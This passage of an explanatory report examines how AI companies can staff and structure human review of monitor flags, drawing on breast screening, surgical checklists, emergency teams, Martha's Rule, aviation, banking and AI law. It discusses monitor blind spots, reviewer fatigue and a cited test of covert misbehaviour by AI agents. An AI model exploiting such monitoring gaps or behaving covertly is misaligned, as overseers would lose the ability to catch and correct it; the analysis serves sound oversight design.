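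A company reviewing AI outputs can use software to enforce independence between reviewers, which gives it an advantage over a hospital ward. The software can hide the first reviewer's verdict and notes until the second has recorded her own, without telling her that she is second. She will still repeat the monitor's mistakes if she starts from its summary, so she also needs the original conversation.

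### One radiologist or two

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme still found only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Some of the rest will have been invisible on the scan or will have grown after it, and no extra reader could have found those.

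The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening in which an AI system first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final result, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening does not find but that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

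| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to at least 20% more interval cancers, and the results ruled that out. They didn't show that it led to fewer, because the difference between the two interval cancer rates, 1.55 with AI and 1.76 without, is small enough that it could easily be chance.

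Screening found 76 extra cancers, but the rates imply a difference of only 11 interval cancers, with about 82 in one group and 93 in the other. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round without harm, and some might never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues argue against the concern that many were harmless, because most of the additional cancers were invasive and the AI group had no more low-grade non-invasive cancers than the other group.

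The AI score determined how many people read each scan, not whether a woman was diagnosed with cancer. The procedure is therefore an organisational routine for allocating reviewers, and it works the same way whoever is on duty. Differences in radiologists' skill cannot easily explain the gain, because the same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

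The change in routing cannot explain the whole gain either. Radiologists in the AI group could see the risk scores, and after reading a scan they could switch on marks showing suspicious areas. Cutting the number of readers on 93% of scans would be unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so this extra information probably explains much of the gain. Showing the marks only after the first reading may also have helped, as it did in Kunar's experiment.

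The trial's designers showed radiologists the scores partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, by making them more willing to recall women with high-risk scans and less willing to recall women with low-risk scans. The radiologists still used their own judgement. They were told to recall women whose scans were in roughly the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

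Other programmes may not get the same results. The trial used one AI product and one make of scanner, in a country that recalls few women. Hernström and colleagues also cite studies in Sweden and Hungary that added AI to screening in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers.

### What thirteen reviewers can read

In the first section's example, a monitor scanning a million conversations a day would send reviewers about 1,090 flags, 90 of them real. At five minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 91 hours a day, enough work for 13 reviewers reading seven hours each. Flags also arrive at weekends, so if reviewers work five days a week, the company needs at least 19 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness.

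If only five reviewers are on duty, they have 35 hours between them, enough to read 420 flags at five minutes each. The company could ask them to read every flag faster, read a random sample, or read only the flags that the monitor ranks highest. The table is based on the assumptions that reviewers recognise 80% of real cases when they spend five minutes on a flag and 50% when they hurry, and that the 420 highest-ranked flags include 75 of the 90 real cases.

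| What the five reviewers do | Flags read | Real cases among them | Real cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag in just under two minutes | 1,090 | 90 | 45 |
| Read a random sample at five minutes each | 420 | 35 | 28 |
| Read the highest-ranked flags at five minutes each | 420 | 75 | 60 |

Thirteen reviewers would have recognised 72, so ranking preserves most of the benefit with well under half the staff. These figures are invented, but the break-even points are useful. Hurrying finds more real cases than random sampling if hurried reviewers recognise more than 31% of them. If they recognise the assumed 50%, ranking finds more than hurrying when the top 420 flags include at least 57 of the 90 real cases. A company can measure both quantities on past cases before it chooses.

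The ranking should also reflect how bad the harm would be, because a 10% chance of a shooting deserves a reviewer's time more than a 90% chance of an insult.

The same reasoning applies to second reviewers. Under the beta-factor model, a second reviewer raises the share of real cases recognised from 80% to 89%. Reviewing every flag twice would take 13 more reviewers and recognise eight more real cases a day. One extra reviewer could check the 84 highest-ranked flags a second time each day. If those included 45 of the real cases, she would recognise about four more, which is half the gain from reviewing every flag twice.

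A large queue harms review by tiring reviewers as well as hurrying them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges actions proposed by a coding agent. In one version, she makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. Her chance of catching a dangerous one then falls by two percentage points with each further action, until it reaches 20%. When the software sent her all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her only the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest automatically, 42% got through, including some she never saw.

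No people took part in this simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. How quickly real reviewers tire is an open question, though Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that Kale and colleagues, in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), detected more misbehaviour by AI agents when they escalated selected cases to people than when they used blanket oversight. This was one comparison in an artificial test of covert misbehaviour, so the result may not hold for a company's ordinary review queue.

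*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to point the other way. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But the odds were not significantly higher in units that did no double-checks, which is hard to explain if reduced checking was causing the errors. Units with more errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or units that target their checks may report errors more honestly.

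### Cases that nobody sees

Better reviewers cannot make up for the dangerous conversations that selective escalation filters out, because no person sees them. In the running example, the monitor fails to flag ten of the 100 dangerous conversations. Ranking the flags and reading only the top 420 leaves another 15 unread. Even perfect reviewers could then catch no more than 75.

MASAI avoided the worst of this problem by giving every scan at least one human reader. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and 45.0% of interval cancers. If radiologists had read only the top-scoring scans, they would not have seen about one in eight of the cancers that screening found. MASAI is therefore good evidence for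 reducing two readers to one on low-risk cases, but much weaker evidence for reducing one to none, which is what AI companies do with every conversation that their monitors don't flag.

Companies have little choice but to filter conversations before human review, since nobody can read a million a day. They can still check the filter. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals use software to screen their language models' output, and have people review the flagged cases and periodically check the screening software. Jarmak likewise recommends reading some unflagged cases to estimate how many real cases the monitor misses.

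A purely random sample would find almost nothing, so it helps to include the kinds of cases where the monitor is likely to fail, as Jarmak advises, and then adjust the results for how common those cases are in normal use. A company could start with conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold and those in languages its monitor handles badly.

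## What do medicine, aviation and banking show about routines?

Hospitals, airlines and banks have relied on formal safety routines for decades, and medicine has tested several of them in large studies. The same routine can seem to halve deaths in one study and change almost nothing in another. Much depends on whether staff carry out the routine and whether anyone with authority acts on its warnings.

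### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a 19-item surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through the items aloud at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The team confirms the patient's identity, operation and any allergies. Its members also introduce themselves by name and role, partly because people find it easier to speak up to colleagues they have already spoken to.

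*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. Many countries then adopted the checklist. Ontario pushed every hospital in the province to use it, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals.

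| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals and by about 8% in Ontario, where the change was small enough to be due to chance. The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. A real fall of 8% would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, and the study's margin of error ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. But the Ontario data rule out a benefit close to the one Haynes and colleagues reported in the eight hospitals.

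One explanation is that surgical teams in Ontario didn't properly use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, took this view in an editorial published with the study. Ontario's hospitals had reported near-perfect compliance, which he thought unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick the 19 boxes after the operation even if the team never paused to go through them.

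This would have to have happened very often to explain the whole gap. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47% whenever a team uses it properly, an 8% fall implies that Ontario's teams used it properly in fewer than one operation in five (0.08 ÷ 0.47 = 0.17), assuming that nobody had done so before. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach suggests a milder version of the same explanation, that a checklist may change a hospital's culture when motivated staff develop it themselves but may not when a government imposes it.

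The first study also probably overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved over the same months would have counted in the checklist's favour, and the teams knew that researchers were watching them. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, and teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after it. A 23-point rise is rather small to have halved deaths by itself. Haynes and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say exactly what caused the improvement, and Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a continuing debate over whether the list itself or the change in culture around it was responsible.

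The checklist probably has a modest benefit, which depends heavily on how teams use it. For an AI company, the more useful lesson is that high reported compliance may not show that people did the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly 100% compliance, but experts still disagreed about whether anyone had done them.

### Calling the emergency team

The closest medical equivalent of an escalation path is the rapid response team, or medical emergency team. Nurses on ordinary wards measure each patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure. If a reading crosses a set threshold, or they are seriously worried for any other reason, they can summon doctors and nurses with intensive-care skills without first persuading the patient's own doctor.

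*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the main trial of these teams. The trial randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. Over six months, cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care together came to 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with a team and 5.86 in the others, a difference of 9% that could easily have been chance.

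Staff did call for help more often, at nearly 9 calls per 1,000 admissions compared with about 3 in the control hospitals. But although the intervention hospitals had set thresholds, trained their staff and put a team on standby, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later had an unplanned admission to intensive care.

This alone could make a good team look ineffective. Suppose a team prevents a third of the bad outcomes among the patients it sees in time. If staff call the team for 30% of the patients who need it, bad outcomes fall by only 10% overall (0.30 × 0.33 = 0.10), which is about what the trial observed. If they call it for 90%, bad outcomes fall by 30%. The one-third is invented, so this doesn't show that the teams worked, but it does show how a failure to escalate can hide the value of the care that follows.

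The result has other possible explanations. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary on the trial, notes that even 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a real difference. In some control hospitals, the cardiac arrest team was already answering calls about patients who hadn't yet arrested, which made the two groups more alike.

The investigators later reanalysed the same data, covering 741,744 admissions, in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*. For every 10-point increase in the share of emergency calls that came before a cardiac arrest or death, there were about two fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions. Some of this link is arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that calling early works. A hospital with fewer arrests makes fewer calls about arrests, so a larger share of its calls will count as early even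 if early calls have no effect.

Later meta-analyses are more favourable. Chan and colleagues pooled 18 studies in *Rapid Response Teams* (2010) and found that cardiac arrests outside intensive care fell by about a third in adults, with no clear fall in hospital deaths. In *Rapid response systems* (2015), Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon pooled 29 studies and found that adult deaths fell too, by 13%. Most of these studies compared the same hospitals before and after introducing a team, which is a weak design in this field. In the MERIT trial, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over time in the two groups of hospitals combined, so a before-and-after study at any one of them might have credited the new team with an improvement that was happening anyway.

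### Martha's Rule

Rapid response teams usually depend on hospital staff to call them. In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in a London hospital, where doctors were treating her for a pancreatic injury from a bike fall. Her parents had repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse. A coroner concluded that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care sooner.

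England's health service responded with a scheme described in NHS England's *Martha's Rule*. Staff must ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. If patients, families or staff think a patient is deteriorating and can't get the treating team to respond, they can bypass that team by ringing a dedicated number for an urgent review by a different one.

Hospitals recorded 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026). About 30% of the calls (5,660) concerned a patient who was acutely deteriorating. Of those, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to some other change of treatment. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives a breakdown by caller for an earlier period, up to March 2026:

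| Who called | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration, as expected given staff's clinical training. Because the scheme exists for people whose concerns have gone unanswered, the 1,153 staff calls suggest that hospital employees often recognise a real emergency but can't get their colleagues to deal with it. In the five-step chain from the first section, they have detected and judged the problem, but the decision step is failing.

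Hospitals already had a routine for finding these patients. Nurses combine readings such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and a high score triggers a review. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 81% of these cases, the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of those low-scoring patients were transferred or had their treatment changed after someone at the bedside noticed a problem that the measurements didn't reflect.

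In the other 439 cases, the score was already high enough to trigger a review by the usual route, but someone still felt the need to call. Of these calls, 360 led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Some of those patients may already have had a review under way, but the standard routine seems to have sometimes failed even when the score was high enough to trigger it.

None of this shows how many lives the scheme has saved, because there is no comparison group and some patients would have received the same treatment an hour later without a call. NHS England publishes the numbers as management information and warns against using them to compare methods of escalation. The numbers also exclude patients who deteriorated when nobody rang. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, a three-year study of the effect on patients' outcomes, has not yet reported. *Martha's Rule in Action*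 (2026), an interim evaluation at three hospital trusts by the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, looked at how hospitals were introducing the scheme. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's account, the weak points included public awareness and access for people who find it harder to speak up.

The scheme has at least not overwhelmed hospitals, which received 1,180 calls in March 2026, while England has roughly 1.5 million admissions a month. Many of the calls that didn't concern acute deterioration were also worth making, since 3,340 of them raised another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication. NHS England is now extending the scheme to emergency departments after a pilot at seven trusts produced 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff, according to its *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026).

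### Challenging the captain

Airlines have faced the same reluctance to speak up and to listen. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer both knew that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but neither insisted. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be assertive.

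This and similar accidents led to training known as crew resource management. It teaches crews how to share work, communicate and make decisions under pressure, on the assumption that a captain will sometimes be wrong and that someone else in the cockpit will often know it. Junior crew learn to state the problem plainly, propose a remedy and ask for a response. Some airlines added a two-challenge rule, under which a first officer who gets no proper answer to two challenges takes control of the aircraft. The rule makes disagreement part of the first officer's job and prohibits the silence that was once considered polite.

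*Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) likewise starts its account of surgical checklists with the air accidents of the 1970s. Medicine borrowed heavily from aviation, but the evidence from aviation is weaker than its reputation suggests. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Crews generally liked the training, and it often improved their attitudes and behaviour in simulators, but the studies couldn't establish that it prevented accidents. Crashes are too rare for an ordinary trial to detect a change in their frequency, and flying became safer over the same decades for other reasons, including more reliable engines and alarms that warn pilots of nearby terrain.

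The problem appears to have outlived the first training programmes. In 1994, the NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents involving US airline crews between 1978 and 1990, and found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge an error in 31 of them. The review covered only accidents, so it can't show how often a challenge prevented one.

Aviation also has a routine for learning from errors that did no harm. In 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

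The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, responded by funding a confidential reporting system and asking the space agency, NASA, to run it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes to NASA rather than to the regulator, which could punish them, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports promptly, which gives people a reason to report. The reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because nobody knows what share of mistakes people report. The system's effect on the accident rate is therefore as hard to isolate as that of crew training.

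### Three lines of defence

Banks have to guard against employees who hide problems or profit from them, as well as against honest mistakes, so their routines separate duties. The general scheme is called the three lines of defence. The unit that takes the risks, such as a trading desk, is responsible for managing them day to day. A separate risk function sets limits and monitors whether the unit stays within them. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

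Dual approval applies the same thinking to single transactions by having one employee enter a payment and another release it. This makes theft harder because a thief needs an accomplice, but it protects less well against mistakes that both people are inclined to make. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had checked the payment, and a US federal court found in 2021 that all three had misunderstood the same setting in the payment software. This is a shared cause in the beta-factor model from the previous section, and a fourth person with the same misunderstanding would have approved the payment too.

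Independent model validation is the banking routine that comes closest to AI oversight. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a portfolio could lose. People who did not build the model, and who don't benefit from its use, test its assumptions and compare its predictions with what happened. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge" and said that this depends on incentives (a reason to look for faults), competence (the skill to find them) and influence (enough standing to get them fixed).

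In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of the other regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The new guidance also explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Companies that cite banking as a precedent for overseeing chatbots and agents are therefore borrowing an approach that US bank regulators do not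 apply to those systems in this guidance.

Nobody has tested the three lines of defence in anything like the MERIT trial. Banks don't adopt them at random, and nobody can observe the losses that a risk function prevents. The best evidence comes from detailed investigations of failures, which show how the routines break down but not how often they work.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades made in London by its Chief Investment Office, which invests the bank's spare deposits. The London office traded so many credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts) that rivals nicknamed one of its traders the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened.

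The bank's monitoring worked. One of its main limits was on value at risk, an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. In January 2012, the unit's trades pushed the entire bank over this limit, and automatic alerts went to senior managers, who approved a temporary increase. At the end of the month, the unit switched to a new model for calculating value at risk, and its reported figure fell by about half overnight, although the portfolio was no safer. The bank's model reviewers had approved the new model on condition that the unit fix certain problems, but the unit never finished fixing them.

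The breach no longer appeared in the reports, and the traders then made the portfolio much larger. Between January and April, the unit breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Another of the bank's risk measures put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the unit dismissed this estimate as garbage, but it turned out to be almost exactly right.

The subcommittee found that staff had routinely reported the breaches to managers, traders and risk personnel, who mostly ignored the reports, disputed the measurement or raised the limit. The bank detected and escalated the breaches, but this had little effect because crossing a limit only triggered a message, and trading continued unless somebody intervened. The people best placed to intervene also had reasons to believe in the trades. A default stop rule, which pauses activity unless someone shows within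 a set time that the alert was false, would have forced the traders to argue for carrying on. It would have helped only if the unit could not change the limit or the model in the meantime.

### Written routines and performed ones

JPMorgan's risk limits, Ontario's checklists and Australia's emergency teams all existed on paper. As the first section explained, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland's *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003) distinguishes a routine's general pattern (its "ostensive" aspect) from what people actually do (its "performative" aspect), and both from the written procedure.

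The gap between how a routine is written and how people carry it out explains much of the mixed evidence. Haynes and colleagues studied teams that were learning to use the checklist with researchers present, while Urbach and colleagues studied hospitals that had declared they were using it. The MERIT trial compared hospitals with and without an emergency team, and its result partly reflects how seldom staff called the team. Such studies measure what happens when an organisation adopts a routine, and provide much less evidence about what happens when people follow it.

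Feldman and Pentland also argue that performing a routine changes it. People learn what a procedure means from what usually happens when they follow it. On paper, a breach of a risk limit at JPMorgan was a reason to cut risk. After enough breaches had led to a higher limit or an argument about the model, everyone involved could reasonably conclude that these responses were the procedure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a subtler version in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to the seals on earlier flights, beginning in 1981, though the design allowed for none. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and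 recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle's safe return from its next flight then seemed to confirm their analysis. When a later flight caused slightly worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that NASA managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. The problem with the seals repeatedly went through the shuttle programme's elaborate pre-flight reviews. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's own managers then withdrew the recommendation. By then, years of successful flights had shifted the burden of proof onto the people who wanted to stop.

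An audit can find a checklist that nobody performs if the auditor watches the work rather than only counting forms. It would have found little wrong with NASA's reviews, because people were conducting them conscientiously against a standard that had drifted. Spotting drift takes someone who compares the risks accepted this year with those accepted five years ago, or someone who wasn't involved in all the earlier cases. The separate team under Martha's Rule has this advantage because its members haven't grown used to how the patient looks over the past week.

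Review of AI systems seems especially prone to this kind of drift, because most flags are false alarms, and each false alarm gives a reviewer a sound reason to take the next flag slightly less seriously. Unlike NASA's engineers, the reviewer can drift without seeing a problem grow worse.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Some of these routines should be easier to run in an AI company than in a hospital. Software can block a model's release until someone has completed each check, and it can record when an alert arrived and when someone opened it. The MERIT investigators needed a large research project to find out how often staff failed to call for help, but a company could calculate the same figure from its logs every week. Software can't make people pay attention, though. Anthropic's users approved 93% or more of Claude Code's permission requests, and staff could come to tick off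 a compulsory checklist just as automatically.

A bigger difficulty is that AI agents can act faster than people can respond. A deteriorating patient usually shows warning signs over hours, and a rapid response team can reach the bedside within minutes. The London Whale's losses built up over months, which gave JPMorgan hundreds of chances to act on a breach. An AI agent can run many commands in the time it takes a manager to read an email about the first one. With fast systems, the software has to pause the activity before escalating it to people, who then decide whether to resume.

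The volume is also far greater for an AI company. The imaginary company in the earlier examples gets about 1,090 flags a day. Martha's Rule brought 1,180 calls in all of March 2026, spread over more than 200 hospital sites, or between five and six calls per site. A hospital can send an experienced clinician every time. An AI company can give that kind of attention only to cases that have already been filtered, or to those that come through a separate channel that few people use.

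A third difference is that AI systems fail in ways nobody has listed, which may make such a channel worth having. A checklist or numerical threshold covers the dangers its designers already knew about. Although medicine has studied dying patients for centuries, the early warning score was too low in four fifths of the Martha's Rule calls about acute deterioration. Those cases were caught because anyone who was worried could call, without having to meet a criterion. The equivalent for an AI company would be a number that any employee, user or outside researcher could ring to reach a team other than the one running the system. For agents that a company uses only internally, staff are the only possible callers, and they would need something like the protection that aviation gives to people who report mistakes.

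AI companies also lack medicine's and aviation's record of past failures. Urbach and colleagues had over 215,000 operations to analyse and still couldn't tell whether an 8% fall in deaths was real. Suppose an AI company has 20 serious incidents in one year, introduces a new escalation procedure and has 10 the next year. Even if the procedure had made no difference and the underlying risk had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. Most companies will have fewer incidents than that, and both their products and their users will have changed between the two years.

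A company in this position can't wait for its accident rate to show whether a routine works. It can measure earlier steps, which happen far more often, such as how often staff escalated cases that met the written criteria, how long each escalated case waited for a decision, and how many breaches led the company to change the limit instead of the system. JPMorgan had the data for the last measure by February 2012.

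## Does the law ask for a person or a process, and who is blamed?

The EU's AI Act requires both human oversight of high-risk systems and written procedures for managing their risks. Newer rules for developers of the most advanced models almost exclusively require procedures. None of these laws sets a maximum share of errors that reviewers may miss. A reviewer who fails to catch a system's mistake may be the only one punished for it.

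### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Most of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk are for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. The rest are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers (the companies that develop a system) and deployers (the organisations that use it) have different duties:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
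|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 17 | Provider | Run a written quality management system, with procedures for testing, managing risk and reporting incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |

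Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, which includes understanding the system's limits, reversing its output, stopping it and remaining aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since clinicians in the chest X-ray study followed incorrect advice even after a warning. Article 26 is more promising because it makes the deployer responsible for giving reviewers authority and support, which they can't arrange for themselves. But neither article specifies how many cases a reviewer may have to judge in an hour.

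The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check will help less if the same problem, such as a blurred photograph, misleads both people. Under the Act, EU or national law may waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are some of the settings where a false match does the most damage.

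Articles 17 and 72 concern organisational routines. The quality management system required by Article 17 must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, so even this process duty involves naming people, though more senior ones. The monitoring after sale required by Article 72 could reveal problems that no single reviewer can see, such as bias in a hiring system, because the provider can collect data on thousands of applicants.

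None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Even then, a general-purpose chatbot won't usually count as high-risk, so Article 14 won't require anyone to read the conversation in which a man tells a chatbot he wants to hurt his former colleagues.

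### Token reviewers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to many automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

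A company could try to avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities therefore say in their guidance that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant information.

Courts have begun to look past formal arrangements to how decisions are actually made. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber shut drivers out of their accounts over suspected fraud. In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

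It is harder to say how a regulator should recognise meaningful review. Some official guidance suggests that regulators should treat a system's decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. But a high agreement rate may only mean that most of the outputs deserved approval, as most of Claude Code's permission requests did. The important measure is how often reviewers disagree when the system is wrong, which nobody can work out from the overall agreement rate.

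### Process duties for frontier developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act's separate rules for such models. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it commit to writing a safety framework, assessing risks before and after release, and reporting serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also decide who in the company manages these risks, who monitors them, who provides independent assurance and who oversees the whole arrangement. This division of responsibilities closely resembles the three lines of defence in banking.

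California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

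Neither set of rules requires a person to approve a model's outputs. This is sensible for products that generate far more text than anyone could read, but it leaves many decisions to the company. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. A company that promises little therefore faces less risk of a fine than one that promises a lot and falls short.

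SB 53 relies on individuals to raise the alarm. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report such a danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. Like the hospital phone line under Martha's Rule, this channel lets someone who has noticed a danger bypass an unresponsive manager.

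### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. By human oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a defendant's risk score. He found three kinds of policy and objects to each:

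| What the policy asks for | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Superficial human involvement is enough to comply |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People are bad at judging when to override an algorithm |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

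His first claim is that people can't do what these policies require of them. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The job also has a basic mismatch, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

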